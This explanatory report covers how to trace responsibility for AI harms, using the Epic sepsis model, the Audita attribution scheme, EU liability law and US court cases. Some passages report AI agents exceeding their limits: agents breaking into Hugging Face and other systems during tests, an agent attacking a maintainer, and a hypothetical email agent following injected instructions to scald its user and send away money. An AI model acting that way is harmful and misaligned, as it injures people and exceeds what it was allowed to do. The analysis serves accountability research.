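Suppose a patient at Michigan in 2019 develops sepsis on the second day of a hospital stay. The score never reaches 6, the antibiotics come eight hours late, and the patient has permanent kidney damage. The patient is invented, but the entries about the model's performance come from the published studies. The duties are a first guess that still needs checking against the law and the contracts.

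| Actor | Control | Knowledge | Duty | Surviving evidence | Forum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic (developer) | Chose the training data, the definition of sepsis and the suggested thresholds | Knew its own test results and how it had defined sepsis | Whatever its contract with the hospital says | Development and test records, held by Epic | The hospital, as a customer; a court, if someone sues | No evidence, if Epic refuses a forum's request for the records |
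| Hospital management (deployer) | Switched the model on and set the threshold at 6 | Could compare scores with outcomes; no independent figures existed before 2021 | To provide safe care | Scores and alert settings; perhaps minutes of the decision | The hospital board; a court | Too many parties, if the hospital blames the model and Epic blames the tuning |
| Doctors and nurses (users) | Could order antibiotics without an alert | Saw the patient; knew that most alerts were false | Professional standards of care | The patient's record | A professional body; a court | Wrong party, if they alone take the blame |
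| Patient (affected person) | None over the model | May not have known that it was running | None in relation to the model | Own medical record, on request | None; the patient is the person owed an account | No evidence, if nobody mentions the model |
| Federal regulators | Could require developers to disclose test results | Little, unless developers or hospitals reported problems | Set by statute | Whatever companies had filed | Congress | No evidence, if nobody had to file anything |

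Every gap in the last column is conditional, because an investigator would use a table like this mainly to decide what to ask next. For example, the minutes of the meeting where the threshold was chosen would show whether anyone at the hospital looked at local data first. If seven out of eight alerts are false, it is understandable for a nurse to ignore one. The absence of an alert may or may not have reassured anyone, so the investigator would have to ask the staff on duty whether they had been waiting for one.

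*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) treats the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum" in medicine. The term refers to responsibilities that nobody has clearly assigned or consistently carried out, not to an absence of applicable law. The table fits that description. Every actor except the patient had some control over the model or the treatment, but it is hard to tell whose job it was to discover that the model performed badly at Michigan.

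### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that doesn't rely on billing codes. Epic told Becker's that it began developing this version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. Evaluators should check dates like these before crediting a correction to public criticism.

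Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

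This study seems to strengthen Epic's argument for local tuning, since the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. All four systems had trained the model locally before using it, so the study can't show how well the model works without local training, and it wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

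According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. If a hospital still using the old version now misses a case, it can hardly say that nobody could have known about the model's weaknesses, because studies of them have been public for years. Its entry under "knowledge" would therefore be quite different from Michigan's in 2019.

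From January 2025, a US federal rule required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including the data it learned from, how they validated it and its known risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. In October 2026 the US health department finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes the requirement (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026; Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

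ONC, the department's health technology office, argued in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of the proposed rule, that the requirements it wanted to cut were already standard in the market, duplicated other rules or hindered innovation. For someone tracing a harm, the change means a hospital may have to negotiate for facts the developer previously had to provide. The Food and Drug Administration is another possible forum because, according to CITI Program, its guidance still treats software that raises time-critical sepsis alarms as a medical device.

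### Why the evidence ends up with someone else

The sepsis case is easier than most in one respect, because the hospital still had the scores and researchers could compare them with what happened to each patient. With many newer systems, the organisation that has to explain a decision never had the necessary records.

An AI product usually has a supply chain. Ryan and colleagues, who cite work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh on the many parties involved, list training data from several organisations, open-source software, cloud services and models that may keep changing after release. Each party sees its own part, so a hospital may not know who labelled the training data, and the labellers don't know which hospitals use the product.

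In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and Jankov (2026) report that companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log what goes in and what comes out, but often fail to log the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing that shaped the result. The provider may also replace the model in the meantime. They conclude that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

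Suppose a lender turns down a loan application in March and the applicant complains in September. The lender has kept the application form and the score, but the company that hosts the model replaced it in June, and nobody recorded which version was running in March. The lender can explain its general policy and run the application through the current model, but neither shows why this applicant was turned down. Even if the lender complied fully with a court order to hand over all its records, the court would learn little about the reason.

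An investigator should therefore ask for specific items from specific parties, and note the date of every request:

- from the deployer, the input, the output, the settings on that day and the name of anyone who reviewed the result
- from the application developer, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds and a log of changes
- from the model's developer, the exact version, the dates of any updates and the test results for that version
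- from the hosting company, the access logs and how long it keeps them

The reason an item is missing matters as much as its absence, but a spreadsheet entry of "log not available" doesn't include the reason. If nobody ever created the record, the system needs better logging. If the supplier deleted it after 30 days, the fault may lie in the contract. If the supplier has it and refuses to share it, a court may be able to force disclosure.

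Access to records also depends on who is asking. Epic said that customers could see the model's formula and accuracy figures, while the Michigan researchers complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Both can be true, since patients and outside scientists aren't Epic's customers. The "surviving evidence" column should list who can see each record as well as who holds it.

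### Measuring how much one actor mattered

When several actors contribute to a harm, the "but for" test can clear all of them, as it did with the two engineers who each approved an unsafe detector. Computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that avoids this. An actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that actor alone. If no such changes would let the actor make a difference, the degree is 0.

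Suppose a committee of eleven votes 11–0 to release a product, with six votes needed. No member could have stopped the release alone. But if five of the others had voted no, the count would have been 6–5, and each remaining yes vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the vote had been 6–5, k would be 0 for each of the six who voted yes, giving each a degree of 1, and the five who voted no would have a degree of 0.

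If a harm got through because three safeguards all failed, and any one of them would have stopped it, then each safeguard's degree of responsibility on this measure is 1, not one third. The outcome depends on each safeguard without anything else having to change, so k is 0. The degree is one third when three separate faults occurred and each was enough to cause the harm on its own. Two faults would then have to be removed before the third made any difference, so k is 2.

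The degrees measure how close each actor came to deciding the outcome. They can't be shares of a compensation bill, because the degrees for the three safeguards add up to 3.

Awkwardly, the measure also gives each committee member who votes for a dangerous product a lower score when the vote is unanimous (1/6) than when five members object (1). An organisation could therefore lower everyone's score by collecting more signatures than it needs, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

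More importantly, the formula leaves out what an actor knew, what it was supposed to do and how much power it had. Suppose that in the invented sepsis case, any one of a working alert, a check by the night nurse and a review by the doctor would have led to antibiotics in time. The company, the nurse and the doctor then all get 1, although the nurse may have had twelve patients and a screen full of false alarms, while the company had years and a team of engineers. At Kenwood, even the student with the crisps gets 1, since there would have been no alert without them. The degree of responsibility belongs beside the causal entries in the trace, where it can show that an actor made no difference, but it can't replace the columns for knowledge, duty and control.

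### When the actors are AI agents

Tracing gets harder when several AI agents split a task, passing instructions and partial results to one another. Even if their messages are logged, somebody has to find the message that caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether automated methods can do this. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, report that the best methods using a language model to judge the log identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

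An investigator who relied on those methods would blame the wrong agent almost half the time and find the right step about one time in seven. Models have become much more capable since 2025, so these figures are best treated as a starting point. Besides reading the log, some newer methods insert faults and replay the run to train a model that finds them, and others change one step at a time to see whether the failure goes away.

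Du and Chen think better judges would not be enough, for two reasons. Nobody can be sure that an ordinary log is genuine and complete, and any party facing a large bill will dispute it. Most methods also identify only one culprit, even when either of two commands would have caused the harm on its own, or when the real failure was that nobody sent a stop command.

Their proposal, Audita, begins by having every agent, robot controller and human supervisor sign each message with a private key. Each message lists the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages with a cryptographic fingerprint, and the manufacturer, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator each hold a copy of the fingerprint. Anyone who later altered a message would change the fingerprint, and the others would notice.

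After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It grades the rest with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, then replays the events without each suspected cause to confirm that the risk of harm falls. It reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference and how much harm resulted. The report can therefore show that a robot arm broke a rule but that the accident would have happened anyway.

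Du and Chen use an example to show why causation alone is not enough to make an agent culpable. A malicious agent could send a dangerous command only when it sees a routine message from an innocent agent. The accident would not happen without the routine message, so the innocent agent gets the maximum degree of responsibility, and an honest replay confirms it. Audita therefore treats an agent as culpable only if it also broke a registered duty. Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that follows the rules can't be found culpable, even if others conspire against it.

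In tests with language models that worked together on school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of the usual method's. Du and Chen also built scenarios based on public records of robot accidents. Audita correctly identified the responsibility they had built into each scenario and assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the language model judges always blamed someone. This difference matters for measurement because a method that always assigns blame cannot identify cases where nobody was at fault. But the scenarios have known answers, and the same team created both them and the method. In a real dispute, people would also disagree about what the duties were.

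Audita's guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. Exact replay requires fixed model weights and software that behaves identically each time. A company that rents a model from a large provider usually can't arrange this, and with hosted models, replay gives only statistical support. Audita also can't detect influences that bypass the recorded channel, such as a manager phoning the control room, and its guarantees require that nobody steals a signing key.

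All of this has to be in place before the harm happens. Audita might settle a dispute between companies that share a warehouse and have agreed to keep a common record. It would have done little for the matplotlib maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked, because whoever was running that agent had never agreed to keep such a record.

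## Checking which duties and liabilities the law assigns

The duties in the sepsis table were a first guess. An investigator can replace them with the duties the law actually assigns by drawing up a second table for the same harm, with a row for each actor. Its columns record what the law required the actor to do to prevent the harm, whether the actor must compensate the harmed person, and what that person would have to prove.

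Which duties and liabilities apply depends on where and when the harm happened and what kind of damage it was, so it helps to record these first. Dates are easy to get wrong because many AI rules take effect in stages, and a product liability law may depend on when the product went on sale rather than when the injury happened. Each actor's legal role also needs to be identified, since it may differ from its everyday role. For example, EU law treats a company that sells another firm's AI system under its own brand as a manufacturer, even though it looks like a retailer.

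Some cells will stay empty, and the investigator should record why:

- *no rule*: no law gives this actor a duty
- *not yet*: the duty exists on paper but starts after the date of the harm
- *excluded*: a liability law exists but leaves out this kind of damage
- *unsettled*: lawyers disagree about whether the law applies, and no court has decided

Even if one statute assigns no duty or liability for a harm, the harmed person may still have a claim under ordinary contract, negligence or discrimination law.

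### Who must prevent the harm under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between the *provider*, who develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*.

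Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the provider's duties. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider must also register the system, keep the logs it controls and correct the system when something is wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it runs and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* adds that rejected job applicants may have a right to an explanation of the system's role. But a deployer generally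 has to keep logs for only six months, so an employer may lawfully delete the logs before a rejected applicant asks for them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm that buys a general chatbot to draft job adverts becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it then uses the chatbot to rank applicants. The chatbot's maker is then no longer the provider of that system.

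Since an amendment in July 2026, the article has specified what the original provider must hand over in such a case: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The firm with the chatbot could therefore have all of a provider's duties without any of the documents it needs to carry them out. An investigator should check the vendor's terms for this restriction.

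Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies what seems to be a gap in the duties the EU AI Act assigns. When a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model only slightly, the result doesn't count as a new model, so the company doesn't become its provider. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must then make sure the modified model complies. The model's documentation could go out of date without anyone having a clear duty to update it.

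### A duty that has not started

Most of the duties on these lists are not yet in force. The Act's high-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and education, were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

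Suppose a CV sorter wrongly rejects an applicant in March 2027. An investigator who copied the duties from Article 26 into the table would mistakenly conclude that the employer broke several of them. The right entry is "not yet", because the duties will not apply by then. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, notes that even after the new dates, the duties will not cover systems already on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If a private employer keeps using the CV sorter unchanged, a rejection in 2029 could also fall outside the high-risk rules.

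The applicant could still rely on discrimination law, which does not depend on these dates. But the applicant would not have the notice and logs that the Act will eventually require, and would have to find another way to learn what the CV sorter did.

### Who must pay under the Product Liability Directive

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the fine does not compensate the person harmed. The main EU-wide source of compensation for injuries is the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

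It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 law continues to govern older ones. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither law. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

The EU Product Liability Directive now counts software as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

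Liability does not depend on fault, so the harmed person has to prove only that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability simply by pointing out that its product learned the dangerous behaviour by itself. The executive in Matthias's example, who is stuck in a learning elevator for half an hour, would still get no compensation because the delay is not an injury.

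The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It also covers financial losses that result from any of these harms. The list does not include a rejected job application, a false accusation or money that simply disappears from an account.

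Several of its rules deal with the kinds of gap described earlier. If two or more companies are liable, the claimant can demand the full amount from any of them, so the claim doesn't stall while they blame each other. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. If the claimant can't identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one or its own supplier within a month.

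### Proving a defect in software

It is hard to prove a defect in software whose records belong to someone else. The Directive deals with this in stages.

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
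3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, it can be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure duty has two weak points. A company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, and the Directive doesn't make clear whether failing to keep a log counts as failing to disclose it. A claimant who needs a log that was never kept may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

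The delay to the AI Act creates the other weak point. The Act's high-risk requirements are safety rules, so a breach of them could probably trigger the presumption of a defect. Claimants can't rely on such a breach until the requirements apply, so the Omnibus also made some injury claims harder to prove, although it didn't change the Directive.

Manufacturers also have defences. They can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may keep or introduce laws that remove this defence for some products. They can usually also avoid liability if the defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if it came from software, an update or a missing safety update under their control. The developer of a hosted model therefore remains exposed to liability for longer than the developer of a model that others have downloaded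 and altered.

### One agent, two harms

Suppose a woman in Spain subscribes in March 2027 to a newly launched AI agent that reads her email, pays her bills and controls her water heater. One company built the underlying model, and another sells the agent under its own brand. The agent has a flaw that makes it follow instructions hidden in incoming emails. Because of one such email, it turns the water heater up to maximum, and she scalds her hand and loses €2,800 in wages. Because of another, it sends €6,000 to a stranger.

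The scald is a physical injury, so if the agent was defective, the company that sells it has to compensate her for the injury and for the €2,800 in wages she lost as a result. A criminal sent the email, but under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes.

The model's developer might also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the brand company let the model act on any email it received. The woman can claim all her damages from the company that sold her the agent and leave the two companies to argue over who caused the defect.

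The same flaw caused the €6,000 loss, but she can't use the Directive to recover it because the transfer injured nobody and destroyed no property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French analysis of what the Directive means for companies that sell agents, makes the same distinction between injuries and lost money.

| Question | Scalded hand and €2,800 in lost wages | €6,000 sent to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
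| Who had to prevent it? | Probably no high-risk duties under the AI Act, since household agents aren't on its list; other safety rules may apply | Probably no high-risk duties under the AI Act; payment and consumer rules may apply |
| Who must pay under the Directive? | The brand company; perhaps the model's developer | Nobody (*excluded*) |
| What must she prove? | A defect, the injury and a link between them, with help from the presumptions | Whatever national law requires, such as a broken contract or carelessness |
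| Can she get the logs? | Yes, a court can order disclosure under the Directive | Only if national rules allow it |
| Can the terms of service block her claim? | No | Possibly, within the limits of consumer law |

If the agent had gone on the market in November 2026, the 1985 law would apply to the scald instead, and every entry in the middle column would need checking again. An investigator should therefore ask when the product went on the market as well as when the accident happened.

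### Contract terms that shift the loss

The last row of the table is often the most important in practice, because many companies address losses from AI in their contract terms. The Directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, but only for losses that the Directive covers.

JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses, ActuIA reports. In the Spanish example, the woman's bank might take the same position, while the agent's terms might limit the seller's liability to a year's subscription fees. If she pays €20 a month, that limit would be €240, or 4% of her loss. She would have to sue to find out whether a court would strike it out as unfair to consumers.

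Other contracts divide the loss between companies. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that pays a victim can normally try to recover the money from the supplier of a faulty component, but it can agree in advance not to do so if the component is software from a small company. Such an agreement changes which company has a financial reason to fix the software, while the injured person gets the same amount either way.

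The AI Act also relies on contracts. A provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If the agreement is vague, the provider may have a legal duty that it can't carry out.

To check whether a contract shifts responsibility, an investigator needs the terms that applied on the day of the harm, since companies revise them often. The investigator should also record who agreed to them. A contract between a school and a software company can settle which of them pays for a harm, but it normally can't take away the rights of students who never signed it.

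### The liability rules that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, including some for kinds of damage that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament over whether to bring back the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared a harmful AI model to a phone charger that explodes and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right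 MEP who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position a week earlier. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) writes that she has repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

The two sides are partly talking about different columns of the table. The AI Act aims to prevent harm, and even if every company obeyed it, the woman who lost €6,000 would have no new right to get her money back. Kokalari's argument is stronger as a case for waiting, since nobody can know how many harms the parts of the Act not yet in force will prevent, but the Omnibus is also what delayed those parts.

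### Companies that blame the machine

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act, so most entries in an American table come from older law on negligence, product liability, discrimination and consumer protection. California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a civil case by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

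The bill stops a defendant from arguing that an AI agent acted by itself, which removes one reason to leave the table's "who must pay" column blank. It creates no new duty and no new right to payment. In the text published as GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. For example, a company could say that it had no way of knowing what the agent would do, or that its customer set the agent up wrongly.

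CAI (2025), a children's advocacy group at the University of San Diego that supported the bill, told the governor that it only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. According to the California Assembly, the industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet had earlier opposed the bill as premature and warned that it would increase liability. CAI says Senate amendments removed the opposition.

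Courts elsewhere have rejected similar excuses without a special law. In one case described in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline lost after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, treating the summaries as Google's own statements. Google had argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The ruling matters beyond search engines because a warning that "AI can make mistakes" is one of the most common ways to pass the risk of an error to the user. Such a warning also doesn't help a person the summary defames, who may never have used the service.

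Schneier supports the ruling but says it could be devastating for Google's summaries. He calculates that an error rate of 10% on more than five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 false summaries a second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, which he doesn't show. He also accepts that most of the errors are harmless, so far fewer would lead to successful claims.

### Dividing fault between the vendor, the user and the customer

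In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs are suing a company that supplies AI to employers. They say Workday's software screened them out of jobs at other companies because they were Black, female, disabled or over 40. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the latest version of the lawsuit go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

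Workday argued that California's discrimination law did not protect applicants who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state. Lin disagreed, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans.

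Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions. The court has ruled that Workday, as the supplier, can't leave the case at this stage just because other companies did the hiring, but it has not decided whether anyone suffered discrimination. In a table, Workday's entry under "who must pay" is therefore "unsettled" instead of "no rule".

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the award against Tesla was about $43 million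 in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of covering a loss.

The jury held McGee responsible for the other 67%. If $43 million is Tesla's 33%, the full compensation is about $130 million, and the driver owes roughly $87 million of it, which he may not be able to pay. Under the EU's Directive, a claimant could demand the full amount from any liable company and would not carry that risk. Still, the verdict avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish described, because the jury held the manufacturer partly responsible along with the distracted driver.

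Tesla has appealed the award, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If compensation is taken as $43 million, that limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. An investigator who recorded $243 million as the consequence of the crash might therefore overstate what Tesla ends up paying.

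State governments have also begun to sue developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14 (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. These cases could establish duties for developers that sell directly to the public. But any penalties may go to the states, so a win might not compensate the people harmed.

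### Agents that break out during a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a security test, which makes the incident harder to place in a table. Jahangir notes that the Commission is also looking into incidents in which Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems during testing. The AI Act has exemptions for research, so it is unclear whether its duties apply.

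Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. ETO AGORA reproduces the wording of both exemptions.

The scientific exemption probably doesn't apply. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the exemption is narrow because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work at laboratory scale under controlled conditions. By that standard, a company that tests a model it intends to sell is doing product research, and an agent that has reached the internet is no longer under controlled conditions. However, a comparison with chemicals law can't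 settle what the AI Act means.

The exemption for testing before release fits better, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it never planned a real-world test and that the agents escaped from a laboratory test. The wording may allow that argument, although it would be odd for a company that tests openly in the real world to have more duties than one whose agents get there through poor containment.

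The answer also depends on what else the company was doing with the model. If it had already released the model, the exemption for testing before release would not apply. If its own staff were using the model for their work, Pistillo argues that the Act probably covers that use, because a company can put a system into service for itself, but calls this an open question. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company that later sells the model may therefore have to account for what happened during its tests.

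So the exemption might leave one of these intrusions uncovered if the model was unreleased, nobody was using it for ordinary work, and a court did not count the escape as real-world testing. An investigator needs to establish these points before recording the intrusion as covered or exempt. The Commission has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for information about their compliance with the Act, according to an interview in Jahangir. On December 4, 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

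The exemptions limit only the AI Act, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence. If it sued in California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only people, not companies. A person might have a claim under the directive if an agent destroyed their private files, but probably not if the agent only copied them.

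Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This suggests that even a potential defendant thinks the rules could be clearer, though a company may also prefer rules that it helped to write.

### Does existing law already cover agents and their developers?

Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company is bound by a contract that an employee signs in its name. If companies weren't liable for an AI's mistakes, they would have a reason to replace people with AI. On this view, courts mostly need to apply existing principles. By contrast, Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

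The cases so far bear on different parts of this dispute.

| Case | Who is in the dock | State in December 2026 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | A deployer | The passenger won | Whether a company can disown what its AI tells a customer |
| Google's AI summaries | A developer that also runs the service | Google lost; the ruling may not be final | Whether a warning passes the risk to users |
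| *Mobley v. Workday* | An application developer | Going ahead, with no finding of discrimination | Whether a supplier answers for decisions that its customers make |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | A manufacturer, with a careless user | A verdict under appeal | How to divide fault between a product and its user |
| State suits against OpenAI | A developer that sells to the public | Only allegations so far | What a developer owes the people who use its chatbot |
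| Break-in at Hugging Face | A developer that was testing its own agents | No known ruling | Whether the law covers tests, and who pays a company that gets hacked |

The rulings against Air Canada and Google support Schneier's view where a company puts an AI system in front of the public. Both companies tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI had told people, and both failed. But these are only two rulings, from different countries, and both concern false statements. An agent that spends a customer's money raises harder questions about what the customer authorised.

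None of the six cases involves a developer whose model another company built into its own product, so they can't show whether Rossini is right about model developers. A harmed person will usually sue the company they dealt with, which is easier to identify and may have more obvious duties, so there could be few rulings against model developers even if the law covered them well.

A better test would be a case where that company had gone bankrupt and the harmed person had to seek compensation from the model's developer. In the Spanish example, the woman could do this under the Directive for her scalded hand if the model itself was defective. To recover the €6,000, she would have to show that national law made the developer responsible for money its model sent away, even though she had never dealt with the developer.

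## Counting which actors and stages are covered

Tracing one harm can reveal a missing duty or record, but it can't show whether it is also missing elsewhere. To look for wider patterns, researchers use a matrix with a row for each kind of actor and a column for each lifecycle stage. They collect a large set of laws, guidelines or tools and place each one in the cells it addresses. Cells with few or no entries are possible gaps.

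Suppose a researcher sorts four documents about gun detectors in schools into a matrix with a row for each actor and a column for each stage. A vendor's test checklist goes under application developers and verification, a state rule on buying surveillance equipment under deployers and planning, and a training manual for guards under users and operation. The fourth document is a set of principles, including one that everyone affected should take part in monitoring the system. The students' row is empty unless the researcher counts that principle, which would mark them as covered during operation even though it gives them no means of monitoring anything.

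### Choices that shape the count

The researcher has to decide what counts as one item. If each document is one item, the EU's AI Act has the same weight as a two-page pledge. Counting provisions, the separate rules within a document, gives the Act more weight, but a duty that a legislature spreads over three clauses may then count three times.

Coders also need a rule for placing items in columns. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews tools that help organisations use AI responsibly and records the stage each tool addresses, which can differ from the stage at which people use it. For example, it counts model cards, which are short summaries of a model's intended use and test results, under statistical modelling, even though their readers may be deciding whether to trust a finished product. Coding by stage of use would have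 put more tools under deployment.

Two people applying the rules should get the same result. Raw agreement is a poor test of this when most cells are empty. Suppose two coders read 100 documents and each finds 10 that address affected people, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 90%. But chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

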